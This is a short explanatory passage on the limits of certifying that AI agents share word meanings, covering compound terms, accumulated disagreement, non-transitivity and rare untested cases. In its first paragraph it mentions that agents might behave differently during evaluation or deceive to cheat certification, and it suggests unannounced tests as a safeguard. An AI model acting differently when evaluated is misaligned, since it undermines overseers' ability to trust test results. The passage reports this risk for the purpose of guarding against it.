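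The agents must also answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably cannot plan the sustained deception needed to cheat, but they list different behaviour during evaluation as a reason agents' meanings may diverge. They suggest unannounced tests as a possible safeguard for more capable agents.

Certification covers single terms, so agents may agree on "high" and "risk" but not on "high-risk". Small rates of disagreement also add up. If a decision depends on five terms and the agents independently disagree on each 5% of the time, they will disagree on at least one term in 23% of cases. Certificates also don't carry over between pairs, so certifying agents A and B, and B and C, does not certify A and C.

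These methods show how agents use messages in the cases tested, but future cases may differ. Two agents that agree about every hat and book in a test may still disagree about a helmet. If such cases make up one event in a thousand, a random sample of 400 events has a 67% chance of containing none. Even if one appears and the agents contradict each other, the term can pass, because one contradiction in 400 comparisons is well within a 5% limit.
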